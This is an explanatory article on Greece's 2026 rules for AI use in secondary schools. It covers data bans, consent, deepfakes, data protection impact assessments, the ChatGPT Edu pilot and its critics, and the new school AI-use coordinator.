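The limits of the ban on behavioural data are easier to see. A teacher who asks "How should I respond to a 14-year-old who keeps interrupting?" is asking about teaching, and nobody could tell who the student is. If she pastes in her notes on one boy's outbursts since September and asks what is wrong with him, she is processing data on his behaviour, even if she leaves out his name.

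### Who can agree for a 13-year-old

According to the eTwinning guide, the decision makes the education ministry the controller, the body that decides why and how to use the data. The processors, which handle the data on the ministry's behalf, are the AI system's supplier and the Diophantus institute, the public body that runs the school network. The Scottish Government's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in schools* explains that in Scotland the controllers are local authorities, which must identify the correct lawful basis themselves.

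Public bodies may handle the personal data they need for a task assigned to them by law, and they usually rely on this legal ground rather than on consent, which parents and teachers often assume is required. For example, the February decision on the myschool information system in the Εφημερίδα της Κυβερνήσεως (the Government Gazette) rests on a 2019 statute, not on parents' consent. Health data require a further justification.

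If students and teachers may freely decline to use AI, one could argue that no Greek school needs it to teach. The ministry can answer that the data are necessary for an activity the student has chosen, but each extra piece of information weakens that argument, which is another reason to keep the amount of data small.

Greece's age of digital consent is 15, under Law 4624 of 2019. The GDPR sets it at 16 but lets member states lower it to as low as 13. The limit applies when an online service is offered directly to a child and relies on consent, so it matters when a student opens her own account at home. A student under 15 needs a parent's consent, so the requirement covers most gymnasio students but not most lykeio students.

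A Swedish case shows that consent may not be valid in a school. An upper secondary school in Skellefteå tested facial recognition for three weeks to record the attendance of 22 students, and argued that it had consent. In 2019 the data protection authority fined the municipality 200,000 kronor (about €20,000), rejecting the consent because students depend on their school and can't easily refuse it. The Greek rules offer more protection against pressure, since refusing must not affect a student's marks. But a student can also withdraw consent at any time, and the school would then have to delete her data, even in the middle of a project.

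The ban on entering personal data seems to apply even with consent. The ministries write "without consent" in the rule on deepfakes but not in the list of forbidden data. On that wording, a school may not put a student's photograph into an AI image editor even if his father has signed a form allowing it.

### Deepfakes

The ban on entering photographs and voice samples rules out nearly every deepfake of a student or teacher, at least in school. If two students agree to swap faces in a film for drama class, their consent makes the deepfake acceptable, but they break the ban by uploading their photographs to produce it.

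Consent matters more for people outside the school. A civics class that fakes a speech by the prime minister does so without consent, even if everyone knows it is a joke. Eleftherios Venizelos, who died in 1936, can't consent, and the ministries' summary doesn't cover the dead. A talking portrait of him for a history lesson seems harmless if the class labels it clearly. The eTwinning guide notes that the EU's AI Act requires labels on deepfakes anyway.

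The ministries forbid "the creation and dissemination" of deepfakes without consent. The ban must be meant to cover creation alone, even though "and", taken literally, requires both. A boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate and keeps it on his computer has already done something to her that she didn't agree to, and he could spread it with one careless click. Strictly speaking, a teacher who shows the class a well-known deepfake to teach them how to spot one is disseminating it, but she is doing what the ministers want teachers to do.

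The best-documented school case in Europe comes from Almendralejo, Spain, where mothers discovered in September 2023 that boys had copied photographs from girls' social media accounts, used an app to turn them into fake nudes and shared them on WhatsApp. In 2024, a youth court gave 15 minors a year's probation.

A school rule on AI in lessons would hardly have prevented this, since anyone can make such images at home on a phone. Other laws do more in these cases. Since 2022 Greek criminal law has punished people who share sexual images of others without the right to do so, whether the images are real, altered or invented. A new EU ban covers the AI systems that make such images. Victims can also use the state's platform against school violence and bullying, which the same two ministries set up by a joint decision of April 2024, published in the Εφημερίδα της Κυβερνήσεως. The AI decision still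 helps head teachers, who no longer have to argue about whether a fake picture counts as an offence.

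## Assessing the risk before use: the ChatGPT Edu pilot as a test

The ban on entering names or grades depends on what teachers type. A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) addresses the same risks before anyone has an account. According to the ministries' Greek summary, a DPIA in line with the GDPR must precede every application of an AI system. "Application" here must mean putting a system into use, since doing a DPIA before each lesson would be impossible.

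### What the GDPR requires

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a DPIA only if a use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. In 2017 Europe's data protection authorities listed nine signs of high risk and advised that a use with two of them usually needs a DPIA. A chatbot for secondary students has at least two, because it involves data on vulnerable people, such as children, and an innovative use of technology. The GDPR would therefore have required a DPIA for ChatGPT Edu without any Greek decision. The Greek rule makes more difference for low-risk tools, such as a translation program that runs on the school's own computer and stores nothing.

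A DPIA has four compulsory parts:

1. A description of the processing: which data the system collects, for what purpose, where they go and how long they stay there.
2. A judgement on whether all of this is necessary and proportionate. If students could do the same exercises without individual accounts, the assessment has to explain why they need them.
3. An assessment of the risks to the people concerned, which here means students and teachers, not the ministry's budget or reputation.
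4. The measures that will reduce those risks.

Whoever carries out the assessment must ask the organisation's data protection officer for advice and, where appropriate, seek the views of the people affected or their representatives. For a school chatbot, the representatives could be student councils, parents' associations and teachers' unions.

Suppose 3,000 students each have 20 conversations with a chatbot in a term, and one conversation in 200 contains something private, such as a parent's drinking or the student's own eating disorder. That makes 300 private disclosures, so anyone assessing the risk has to assume they will happen and look at how they are handled. The risk is high if they stay on the system for three years and any teacher in the school can open them. It is much lower if the system deletes them after a month and only one named person can open them, and only after a serious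 incident. Telling students to keep private matters out would help a little, but not much, because upset students are the least likely to remember the advice.

The three-year period in this example comes from an amendment on digital tools in education submitted to parliament in October 2025. Under the amendment, personal data entered into schools' AI applications would be kept for three years and then deleted. The same period would apply to an account name and to a message about a student's family, and a DPIA would have to justify it for each.

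If a high risk remains despite the planned measures, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice, plus six more in complicated cases, and can forbid the processing. The weakness is that the organisation that wants to use the system also judges whether the remaining risk is high enough to consult the authority.

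Governments must also consult the authority when they draft laws, or rules based on laws, that concern personal data. The joint decision is such a rule, so the ministers should have consulted the Greek authority on the draft. The summary doesn't mention whether they did.

The GDPR doesn't require anyone to publish a DPIA. The 2017 guidelines recommend publishing at least a summary, particularly when a public body's plans affect members of the public. Some content, such as known security weaknesses, should stay confidential. A parent who wants to read the assessment would have to rely on Greek law on access to public documents.

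### The ministry or the school?

The education ministry, not the school, must carry out the DPIA because the ministry is the controller. The AI system's supplier and the Diophantus institute are only processors. This arrangement is sensible because Greece has more than 3,000 public secondary schools, and few have a teacher who could assess how an American company stores its data. The GDPR lets one assessment cover many similar uses, so a single assessment of ChatGPT Edu could cover every school that uses it in the same way.

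However, a national assessment can miss local risks. Students in a special school will mention their health far more often than the average student, and students on a small island are easier to identify. The ministry would have to cover such schools separately or tell them its assessment doesn't apply.

The controller also needs a contract with each processor. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor may use the data only on the controller's instructions and needs permission before passing them to another company. It must also help with the DPIA, and delete or return the data when the service ends. If a supplier used students' conversations for its own purposes, such as training a new model, it would count as the controller for that use. OpenAI says that by default it doesn't train its models on what people write in ChatGPT Edu.

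These roles are easier to check when a state institute runs the system. In *Απάντηση στην Ερώτηση και ΑΚΕ με αριθμ. πρωτ. 5699-550/28-5-2026* (2026), the education ministry told members of parliament that it is the controller for the myschool information system and that Diophantus is the processor. The main servers are in Patras, the backup is in Athens, and the system uses no cloud services. Data leave the EU only for Greek schools abroad. Diophantus is certified in information security and personal data protection.

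The ministry would have to secure the same things for ChatGPT Edu by contract. Since 2025, OpenAI has let European customers of this version store their data in Europe, so parents would need to know whether the ministry chose this option.

### Later reviews and unauthorised applications

The ministries require regular risk assessments but give no interval in their summary. The GDPR requires a review at least when the risk changes. With a chatbot, the risk can change without the school doing anything, because the company replaces the model behind the same login. A new version might remember earlier conversations, accept speech or search the web, and each of these changes what happens to a student's data. A yearly review in September would miss a feature added in November. The ministry therefore needs advance notice of new features from the supplier and the ability to keep them switched off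 until someone has assessed them.

The decision also bans the "unauthorised development or use" of AI applications. The ministries don't explain in the summary who gives the authorisation, but it may be the ministers of education and digital governance. The October amendment would let them decide jointly which AI applications schools use, for what purpose and with what technical features. A scientific committee of 25 to 50 members would advise on whether tools suit teaching. Carassava also refers to "approved applications".

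If parliament passed the amendment as tabled, it would also be an obvious legal basis for the May decision, which the same two ministers issued jointly. The amendment covers both primary and secondary education, so in that case the ministers would have chosen to leave primary schools out of the decision.

A national list would make most cases simple, because anything missing from it would be unauthorised. Four cases would remain awkward or at least worth thinking about:

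- A teacher at home asks a free chatbot for five questions on the French Revolution. She enters no student data and no student uses the tool. Read literally, the ban might cover her, but it makes more sense to apply it to systems that students use or that receive school data.
- A teacher uses ChatGPT Edu to build a custom GPT, a version of the chatbot with her own instructions and materials. This is development of a sort, but approval of the product should include its ordinary functions. If she connects her version to an outside service that receives students' messages, she needs fresh approval.
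- A 17-year-old studying computing at a vocational lykeio trains a small program to sort photographs of leaves. He has developed an AI application, and he is also learning his trade. His teacher's permission ought to be enough, or the rule would stop the lessons that need AI most.
- A student builds a chatbot that imitates her chemistry teacher and puts it online. The ban must be meant for cases like this, even if the result is funny and harmless.

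### How the pilot began

The state's own use of ChatGPT Edu is the most important test of the duty to assess risks before use. On 5 September 2025, in Thessaloniki, the Greek government signed a memorandum of cooperation called "OpenAI for Greece" with OpenAI, the Onassis Foundation (a Greek charity) and Endeavor Greece (which supports start-ups). Such a memorandum usually records the parties' intentions, so it can't replace a data-processing contract.

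The fullest public account of the plan comes from a parliamentary question that two PASOK members, the former prime minister George Papandreou and Stefanos Parastatidis, put to the education minister on 7 April 2026. They drew on a note from the prime minister's office and on press reports, and set out four stages:

| Period | Planned stage |
|---|---|
| October–November 2025 | Teachers learn to use ChatGPT Edu |
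| December 2025–February 2026 | Teachers use it in their daily work |
| March–June 2026 | Students learn to use it, and use it for assignments and projects under supervision |
| School year 2026–27 | The whole school community makes full use of it |

Teachers were to create their own versions of the chatbot to plan lessons, write tests and help with administration. Students were to use it for individual learning, ideas, foreign languages and research projects. The product has no advertising, gives teachers and students different kinds of account, and lets a school vary access by age or class. These features would help the ministry write a favourable DPIA, because they give a school much more control than free chatbots for the general public do.

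The Tipping Point in Education, a Greek organisation that works with OpenAI, was to train the teachers and students. The organisation and the Institute of Educational Policy also ran a broader course in generative AI for 1,044 teachers, Skai reported in July. The pilot's twenty schools might employ about 600 teachers, so this course probably reached well beyond the pilot.

In January 2026 OpenAI announced a second programme, "Education for Countries", whose members include Greece, Estonia, Slovakia, Jordan and Kazakhstan. It offers governments ChatGPT Edu, training, certificates and large national studies of how AI affects learning and teachers' productivity. In a statement on the company's website, Zacharaki called the pilot a substantial step towards the school of the future. Papandreou and Parastatidis complained that the ministry's own website had no comparable announcement.

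### Which schools, and what happened next

Accounts differ on whether the 20 schools are lykeia or gymnasia. The headline in Πολίτης refers to ChatGPT in 20 gymnasia. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights organisation, wrote of "20 high schools" in *We submitted a FOIA before the Greek Ministry of Education* (2025), which many readers would take to mean lykeia. Neither is strong evidence, since English writers use "high school" for both types of school and a headline may use *gymnasio* loosely.

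The safest description of the pilot sites is 20 public secondary schools, the wording that Homo Digitalis (2026) and four members of parliament later used. The pilot may well include both gymnasia and lykeia. Zacharaki said in July that the ministry was going ahead with ChatGPT Edu in the Public Onassis Schools, as Πούλος reports, and these state schools, supported by the Onassis Foundation, include both types.

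Whether the pilot includes gymnasia or only lykeia matters because students in the first year of gymnasio are about 12, and OpenAI's general terms set a minimum age of 13. A pilot limited to lykeia would avoid that problem, and most of its students would also have reached 15, Greece's age of digital consent.

Zacharaki's remark also suggests the programme was to continue in 2026–27. The planned "whole school community" most likely means everyone in the participating schools, since giving accounts to every secondary student in Greece would be a far larger step.

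There is little evidence of results. In July Πολίτης described the pilot as still under way and aiming to create a "digital Socrates" that develops critical thinking. In an October article in Athens Voice, Nikos Vanikiotis explained how technology becomes a tool of empowerment in the Onassis schools. Such accounts can describe what teachers do with the tool, but showing that students learned more would require a comparison with similar classes that didn't have it. The comparison would also need an exam without the chatbot, because in the Turkish experiment large gains in practice disappeared once students worked alone.

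### The critics' questions

Homo Digitalis asked the ministry for the memorandum and the legal documents that should accompany the project on 8 September 2025, three days after the signing. Greek law gives a public body 20 days to hand over documents or explain a refusal, but more than six months after its request, the organisation reported that the ministry had silently refused to respond.

On 30 March 2026, 22 civil society organisations and experts sent Zacharaki an open letter. The signatories included the Network for Children's Rights, the Hellenic League for Human Rights, the Greek Forum of Migrants and a national association of IT professionals. They objected that the ministry had not consulted teachers, students or parents. They also asked how it had chosen the schools, what data the system collected and which private companies managed that data.

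Members of parliament took up the letter within days. Georgios Manousos submitted a question on 3 April, Papandreou and Parastatidis followed on 7 April, and Giota Poulou, Theodora Tzakri, Michail Chourdakis and Rallia Christidou submitted a third on 20 April. All of them asked whether anyone had carried out a DPIA. Manousos and the group of four also asked who the controller was, whether OpenAI had signed a data processing contract, and whether data would leave Greece. Papandreou and Parastatidis asked which administrative act had authorised the pilot and whether anyone had assessed the tool's suitability for teaching minors.

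If it was unclear until the May decision who the controller was, nobody clearly had the duty to carry out the DPIA or to respond if a student asked for her conversations to be deleted. The ministry, the Onassis Foundation and the schools could each have assumed that another was responsible.

The legal rules on data transfers are fairly straightforward. A European body may send personal data to the United States if the recipient takes part in the EU–US data privacy framework, or under standard contract clauses approved by the European Commission. Storing conversations in Europe reduces transfers but doesn't always eliminate them, because a support engineer who opens a file from California is also receiving data. The ministry would need to know who can open files from the United States.

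Some of the other criticisms are weaker. The critics point out that Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate. The case concerned the public version of ChatGPT, including its training data and lack of age checks. It is a good reason to examine the company's promises closely, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Edu breaks the law. The letter also mentions OpenAI's work with the US Department of Defense. This may affect how far people trust the company, but it has no direct bearing on how OpenAI handles Greek students' work.

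Homo Digitalis and the group of four also asked for documents under Law 4961 of 2022, which requires Greek public bodies that use AI to meet certain duties, including assessing the algorithm's impact. The law mainly covers systems that make or support decisions about people, so the ministry could argue that it does not apply to a chatbot used for brainstorming. That argument would fail if a school used the chatbot to suggest marks. A bill to apply the EU's AI Act in Greece, *Μέτρα εφαρμογής του Κανονισμού (ΕΕ) 2024/1689*, would amend this law, so the duties may change.

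### Dependence on one supplier

Homo Digitalis warned in September 2025 that widespread adoption would "inevitably" make Greek education dependent on foreign companies and their closed software. The danger is real, although "inevitably" is too strong.

Suppose 600 teachers in 20 schools each build three custom versions of the chatbot. If the ministry changed supplier, they would have to rebuild all 1,800. Teachers can copy the instructions as ordinary text, so each might take ten minutes, for a total of 300 hours, which is a minor burden for 20 schools. For 3,000 schools of the same size, the total would be 45,000 hours, and the ministry would also have to retrain teachers and replace certificates based on ChatGPT. OpenAI could therefore raise its price considerably before switching became worthwhile for the ministry.

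The pilot therefore creates little dependence, but dependence is easiest to prevent at this stage. The ministry could require that teachers can export everything they make, train them in skills that work with any chatbot, and connect a second product to the school network. A contract should also specify what happens to the data if either side ends it.

Manousos and the group of four asked whether the ministry had considered open-source alternatives, while Papandreou and Parastatidis asked more generally about other technologies and ways of running the programme. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own machines. Greece's Athena research centre has released open models for Greek, called Meltemi and Krikri. If Diophantus ran one on its servers in Patras, students' conversations could stay in Greece, and no company could withdraw the model or change it without warning.

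The state would then have to pay for the hardware, keep the service running when thousands of students log in at once, and build its own protection against harmful answers. OpenAI does this work for its customers. Open models also give less insight than the critics suggest. Researchers can test one thoroughly, but having all its parameters doesn't explain why it gave a student 1922 instead of 1912 as the year Thessaloniki joined Greece. The AI Act relaxes some duties for open models but doesn't direct schools to prefer them, although the group of four wrote that it points towards open models in education.

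A pilot would have been a good way to compare ChatGPT Edu with an open model. Ten schools could have used one and ten the other, with the same training and exams. If the open model had done nearly as well, the ministry would have had a real alternative when it negotiated the price.

### The ministry's and OpenAI's answers

Greek ministers have 25 days to answer a written question. The ministry doesn't appear to have published an answer to any of the three questions about the pilot. A ministry answer of 3 June, *Απάντηση στην Ερώτηση με αριθμ. πρωτ. 4712/23-4-2026* (2026), is about a different project, EduPlan.AI, a €3 million system to predict how many teachers each school will need. In it, the ministry said that the tender requires the contractor to comply with the AI Act. It also said that a passage in the tender describing a platform for parents, teachers and students to evaluate schools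 had been included by mistake.

That answer took about six weeks. So did the answer about myschool, which went to the same four members who had asked about ChatGPT Edu in April. The ministry can evidently give details about an AI project or a data system, although it does so somewhat late.

Zacharaki answered in general terms in July, telling iefimerida that she would worry more about a school that ignored AI and left students to manage it alone. She cited the joint decision, ChatGPT Edu and the state's EduAI system as evidence that Greece had moved from theory to practice. This is a fair argument for having a pilot, but it doesn't address the critics' main complaint, which was about documents such as the DPIA.

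OpenAI's case rests mostly on the product's features: a closed environment, separate accounts, no advertising and no training on conversations by default. These commitments are useful, but a DPIA has to check them against the contract and, because defaults can be changed, against the settings that Greek schools actually use.

### Did the rules come too late?

The central objection is that Greece wrote its rules after students had begun using the tool. Set out in full, it runs roughly like this:

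1. Students were using ChatGPT Edu before 12 May 2026.
2. Until then, schools had no rules for it.
3. Rules and risk assessments should come before use.
4. The pilot therefore exposed students to risks that nobody had properly assessed.

The claim about timing is almost certainly right. Students were scheduled to start in March, and Manousos wrote on 3 April that the programme had already reached them. Some schools may have started later, as there are no public figures for how many students have accounts or when they received them. But lessons in Greek secondary schools end in May, so at most about three weeks of teaching remained when the Gazette published the decision. Students must have done nearly all of their first round of classroom use before the rules came out.

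The GDPR and the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions already applied to schools, but the specifically Greek rules, such as the ban on entering grades into AI tools and the limit on AI-written assignments, did not yet exist. A teacher who entered a student's grade in April might have complied with the GDPR if the ministry had assessed and allowed this, but doing the same in June would have broken the Greek decision.

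Whether rules should come before a pilot depends on the rule. Ministers can learn from a pilot how much help with an essay is too much, or how a teacher can supervise 25 conversations, and rules written without that experience may be poor. It is therefore acceptable in principle to try a tool in 20 schools before writing national rules on assignments.

A DPIA is different because it is meant to change the plan while that is still easy, and the GDPR requires it before the processing starts. The critics could have chosen an earlier date than March, because teachers also have data protection rights and were due to start using their accounts in December 2025, or in October if they trained on them. An assessment finished in February would have been too late for the teachers, though still in time for the students.

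The conclusion therefore depends on a document that the public hasn't seen. The ministry had no duty to publish the DPIA, so its silence doesn't prove that none exists. It also had good reason to carry one out, and officials who remembered the ministry's experience with Webex would be very unlikely to have forgotten it. The ministry used Webex, a video service from the American company Cisco, for lessons when schools closed during the pandemic. The Greek data protection authority found gaps in the ministry's DPIA for the service in 2020 and reprimanded the ministry in 2021 for failings that included poor information for users.

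On the other hand, if the ministry had finished a DPIA, it could easily have answered three parliamentary questions and an open letter by giving the date of the assessment, without revealing any commercial terms. Its failure to do so makes it somewhat more likely that the assessment was late, incomplete or missing. This is still a guess, since the ministry may just be slow to reply.

A missing DPIA would breach the GDPR even if no students were harmed, and the authority can act on it afterwards. In 2024 it fined the migration ministry €175,000 over surveillance systems in refugee camps, partly because the ministry's impact assessments were inadequate. Homo Digitalis was among the organisations that brought the case.

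For the 2026–27 school year, the ministry can no longer argue that the rules were unclear. The decision requires a DPIA before a system goes into use, and the ministry is the controller. Even if it assessed the pilot properly in 2025, a wider group of students and a newer model would call for a review. It could answer most critics with a two-page summary giving the date of the assessment, where OpenAI stores students' conversations, how long it keeps them, and who can read them.

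## The AI-use coordinator, training and enforcement

The education ministry carries out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) centrally, before anyone logs in. The decision makes an AI-use coordinator responsible for noticing problems in each school after that, such as a teacher pasting a class's marks into a chatbot. This role did not exist in Greek schools before May 2026.

### What the coordinator does

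The ministries' Greek summary lists three tasks for the coordinator: monitoring whether colleagues and students use AI tools properly, coordinating their participation, and answering questions about safety and data protection. Cedefop mentions only the first and third, but coordinating participation may well take the most time. Because AI use is voluntary, someone has to know which teachers offer it, in which classes, and whether students who decline have something else to do.

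Monitoring could take several forms. A coordinator in a school with 30 teachers can't sit in on all their lessons, but she could ask each teacher once a term which tools they use and for what. She would learn more by reading students' conversations with AI, but she would also learn private things, such as who is unhappy at home. The ministries don't mention such a power in the summary, so she would be wise not to assume she has it.

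The summary also doesn't mention who appoints the coordinator, how long the term is, what qualifications are needed, or whether the role brings extra pay or fewer teaching hours. The closest existing model is the teacher in charge of a school's computer lab. Under rules from 2020, the teachers' assembly (all of a school's teachers, meeting as a body) chooses that person. Interested teachers come forward, and the assembly proposes one of those due to teach computing at the school.

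Schools could choose the coordinator in much the same way, but without the lab rules' limit to computing teachers. Computing teachers know about passwords and software, but they may not know when using a chatbot spoils a history essay. A literature teacher who uses AI often and reads the rules carefully might do the job better.

### Three roles that are easy to confuse with it

| Role | Main job | If a teacher asks to use a new AI app |
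|---|---|---|
| AI-use coordinator | Monitors AI use in one school and answers questions | Checks whether the app is authorised and explains the rules |
| Head teacher | Runs the school | Settles disagreements and deals with breaches |
| Data protection officer | Advises the ministry on data protection law and monitors whether it complies | Advises on the DPIA, if the ministry considers the app |
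| Teacher in charge of the computer lab | Looks after the lab | Installs the app or gets it working |

A ministerial decision of 2002 sets out the duties of heads, deputy heads and teachers' assemblies, so the head's authority doesn't come from the AI decision. According to the short guide to running a school, the head must also try to make the school a place where teachers receive training. A coordinator who runs a workshop for colleagues is therefore helping with a duty the head already has.

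Under the GDPR, nobody may instruct a data protection officer on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The ministries don't mention any such protection for the AI-use coordinator, who may have to tell a head teacher who takes part in her evaluation that an app he favours is not authorised.

### A classmate's photograph in an image generator

Suppose a class of 14-year-olds is making posters in the computer room. Giorgos uploads a photograph of his classmate Anna to a free image generator, turns her into a pig and shows the result to the boys beside him. He has broken the ban on entering photographs and probably the ban on unauthorised applications. If the picture counts as a deepfake, he has also broken the rule on deepfakes, because Anna didn't consent.

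The ministries don't set out a procedure in their summary, although they include incident handling among the topics for teacher training. The general duties of the people involved, together with the GDPR, suggest roughly this order:

1. The supervising teacher stops the activity and writes down the time, the app and what Giorgos uploaded. She doesn't copy the picture to her own phone.
2. The coordinator finds out where the photograph came from and whether anyone had authorised the app, and tells the head the same day.
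3. The head speaks to both families and decides with colleagues how to discipline Giorgos. If this is part of a pattern of bullying, Anna's parents can also use the state's reporting platform.
4. The ministry, as controller, decides with its data protection officer's advice whether this is a personal data breach that it must report.
5. Somebody asks the company to delete the photograph and the picture. Giorgos can do this from his account if he has one, and Anna's parents can also demand it under the GDPR.

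The fourth step has a deadline because a controller must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. The school is part of the ministry's administration, so a cautious coordinator would assume that the 72 hours start when the school finds out. If she waits until the next staff meeting to report the breach, the ministry may miss the deadline.

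Whether the incident is a breach in this sense depends mostly on where the photograph came from. If Giorgos took it from a folder of class pictures on the school's computer, data in the ministry's care have gone to an outside company, and the ministry should treat it as a breach. If he copied it from Anna's Instagram account, the school never held the data. It would still have to deal with the bullying, but it might have nothing to report to the authority.

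If Giorgos does the same thing at home in the evening, the coordinator has much less to do. The GDPR doesn't cover what individuals do for purely personal purposes, and no teacher is supervising. The head can still act if the picture causes trouble at school the next day. If the picture is sexual, the case belongs with the police, and teachers should not collect copies as evidence.

### One event a year

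Each school has to organise at least one activity a year to inform students and parents about AI. The Greek word in the summary is *drasi*, which is broader than "session". An evening talk would qualify, and an online meeting or a student-run workshop for parents probably would too, but a leaflet sent home probably would not.

If "annual" refers to the school year, schools have until June 2027 to hold their first event under the rules. An autumn event would be more useful, because students and parents need to know that AI is optional before a teacher first offers it. Parents could also learn there what the ministries' summary leaves unclear, such as whether a teacher will respect a parent's objection if the child wants to take part.

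One event will miss many families. If 60 parents come to a school with 300 students, at least four families in five will hear about the rules from their children or not at all. The parents who come are also likely to be the ones who already talk to their children about chatbots. A school could reach more families by adding ten minutes to the meetings where teachers discuss students' marks, which parents have a stronger reason to attend. Parents who don't read Greek well would need a translation, and the ministry could produce one for the whole country far more cheaply than 3,000 schools could each produce their own.

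### What teachers learn

The ministries list five subjects for teacher training: how AI works, its risks and biases, protecting personal data, writing prompts, and handling incidents. The IEP's approval is meant to keep the courses scientifically sound and consistent in quality.

Cedefop writes that schools must organise both this training and the yearly event. In the Greek summary, the duty on "each school unit" covers only the event. The ministries add that training will also take place, but they don't say who must provide it or whether teachers have to attend. The Greek version is more plausible, since few schools could design a course and get the IEP to approve it on their own.

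The list suits a coordinator, who needs to know about data protection and incidents, better than an ordinary teacher. A physics teacher mostly needs to know which exercises a chatbot helps with and which it ruins, but none of the five topics on the list covers teaching a particular school subject. The list also doesn't mention how to review a mark that an AI system suggests, although the ban on fully automated assessment depends on teachers doing that well.

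Teachers seem to need the legal part. Σμαροπούλου (2025), in *Εκπαιδευτικός νομικός αναλφαβητισμός στην ψηφιακή εποχή* ("Educational legal illiteracy in the digital age"), argues that educators in the Greek public sector need more legal awareness to use AI. In July, two months after the decision, Μαντενιώτης described teachers as only slowly learning their rights and obligations. They may need the technical part too. Vasilis, a primary teacher he interviewed, recalled pupils asking him whether he knew about ChatGPT.

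National training rules have also mattered more since July, when the EU dropped the AI Act's requirement on staff knowledge of AI.

### How many teachers have had training

The clearest figure is still the 1,044 teachers in the second round of GenAI Empowered Educators, a course the IEP ran with The Tipping Point. Skai reports that the round had finished by the end of July 2026 and had twice as many teachers as the year before, which makes a little under 1,600 over two years if nobody attended twice. More than 67% of the second group work outside the big cities, from Alexandroupoli near the Turkish border to the tiny islands of Koufonisia. Piraeus Bank supported the programme as part of its corporate responsibility work.

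The spread across the country is encouraging, because teachers in small island schools have the fewest colleagues to ask for help. But the total of 1,044 participants is small. They came from all levels of education, including primary schools, and even if each had worked in a different public secondary school, two thirds of those schools would still have had nobody who took part in that round.

At the same pace, training one coordinator for each of Greece's roughly 3,000 public secondary schools would take about three years, even if coordinators took every place. If the programme doubled again, the second and third rounds together could provide a coordinator for every school by the summer of 2027. But Greek teachers often change schools, so a school whose coordinator leaves in June would need a newly trained one in September.

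These figures also count participants. They don't measure whether teachers now write better prompts or have stopped entering students' names. A short test before the course and another six months later would measure this fairly cheaply.

### Since September 2026

Schools opened in September for their first full year under the rules, but it is hard to tell how many have appointed a coordinator. They would naturally have done so at the start of term, when teachers' assemblies share out the year's extra duties. The ministry could count coordinators through myschool, the schools' information system, and publish the total without identifying anyone.

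In November the ministry's secretary general, Giannis Papadomarkakis, spoke to the Thessaloniki newspaper *Makedonia* about the digital transformation of education. Καραβασίλη (2026) published the interview as *Οι διαδραστικοί πίνακες στα σχολεία, το ψηφιακό φροντιστήριο και το ChatGPT Edu* ("Interactive whiteboards in schools, the digital tutoring school and ChatGPT Edu"). The equipment and services named in the headline affect the coordinator's work in different ways. The coordinator has little to check when a chatbot is used on an interactive whiteboard, but much more with individual ChatGPT Edu accounts.

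A coordinator also depends on other people's decisions. She can't tell a colleague whether an app is authorised until someone publishes a list of authorised apps, and she can't send students to the school network's secure login until the network supports the app. Even if a school names its coordinator on time, for some months she may only be able to repeat the prohibitions. Repeating them is still useful, because staff can follow "no names, no marks, no photographs" without a list.

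### Workload and the unions

If the job takes two hours a week, including answering colleagues' questions, writing a short report to the head and preparing for the yearly event, coordinators in 3,000 schools would spend 6,000 hours a week on it. That is the teaching time of about 300 full-time teachers at 20 hours each. At €25,000 a year per teacher, relieving every coordinator of two lessons a week would cost the state around €7.5 million a year. That is not a large sum for a national school system, but if the ministry doesn't pay it, the coordinators will do the work in their own time.

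Working hours are a contentious issue for OLME, the secondary teachers' federation. In 2013, during the debt crisis, the government required secondary teachers to teach two more hours a week. OLME planned to strike during the Panhellenic exams, and the government responded with a civil mobilisation order, which obliges people to work. An unpaid duty of two hours a week would remind many older teachers of that dispute.

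OLME has also called on its members to boycott individual teacher evaluation, and teachers could see a colleague who "monitors" their AI use as an evaluator under another name. The ministry's statement that AI use has no link with evaluation is a good answer to this concern, and it would be more convincing if coordinators kept no notes on individual colleagues.

The primary teachers' federation, ΔΟΕ, called for a discussion among educators about AI in its text on collective planning in primary schools, *ΔΗΜΟΤΙΚΑ Συλλογικός προγραμματισμός ΦΑΣΗ 2-Β, Γ / 2025-2026* (2026). It asked what the priorities should be for educational needs, infrastructure and labour rights, and connected access to AI tools with social conditions. The decision doesn't cover primary schools, but a gymnasio teacher could ask the same questions about the coordinator's role.

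How hard it is for a head to find a coordinator depends on the school, and the pilot makes it look easier than it is. According to Parapolitika, a Greek news site, the 20 pilot schools include 14 model and experimental ones, and the students due to take part were in the first two years of lykeio. Model and experimental schools choose their teachers for extra qualifications, so they can easily find someone who wants the job. In an island gymnasio with eight teachers, the computing teacher may be there only two days a week. If nobody else is willing, the head may end up as coordinator and have to monitor her own decisions.

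AI is optional, so a school where nobody uses it in lessons has almost no teaching for the coordinator to oversee. But students will still hand in essays written by a chatbot at home, and colleagues will still ask the coordinator what to do about them.

Sharing a coordinator could help small schools, just as the GDPR lets several public bodies share a data protection officer. But the ministries write that the role exists "in each school unit", so sharing might require an amendment.

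### What happens to someone who breaks the rules

The ministries don't mention any penalties in their summary. The rules may not need penalties of their own, because schools, the civil service and the data protection authority can already punish most breaches. Two ministers also couldn't create a new crime by joint decision unless a statute authorised it.

Greek secondary schools can discipline students with anything from a spoken warning to suspension or, in serious cases, a transfer to another school. If Giorgos had photographed Anna in class, the school could punish him under the 2024 phone rules without mentioning AI.

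On any sensible reading, the rule that AI use must not affect assessment doesn't stop a teacher from giving a very low mark to an essay written by a chatbot. The rule protects students who use AI as permitted or decline to use it, whereas a student who hands in a chatbot's essay has given the teacher no work of her own to mark. Still, the teacher would do better to have her write it again at school than to punish her on a suspicion, since neither detectors nor teachers can reliably prove who wrote a text.

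**Teachers.** Permanent teachers in public schools are civil servants, and the civil service code treats a breach of duty as a disciplinary offence. Penalties range from a written reprimand through loss of pay to dismissal. A binding decision makes such a case easier to bring because it replaces a general duty to be careful with students' data with a list of what a teacher may not enter into an AI tool. The coordinator would presumably just speak informally to a teacher who once forgot to delete a name from an essay, but a teacher who built profiles of his students for a private tutoring business should expect much more serious consequences.

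If the coordinator is supposed to monitor proper use and misses a breach, parents may blame her, even if she had no time for the job and no power to stop anyone. The ministry could prevent this by stating that she is responsible for her advice and her reports to the head, not for what her colleagues do.

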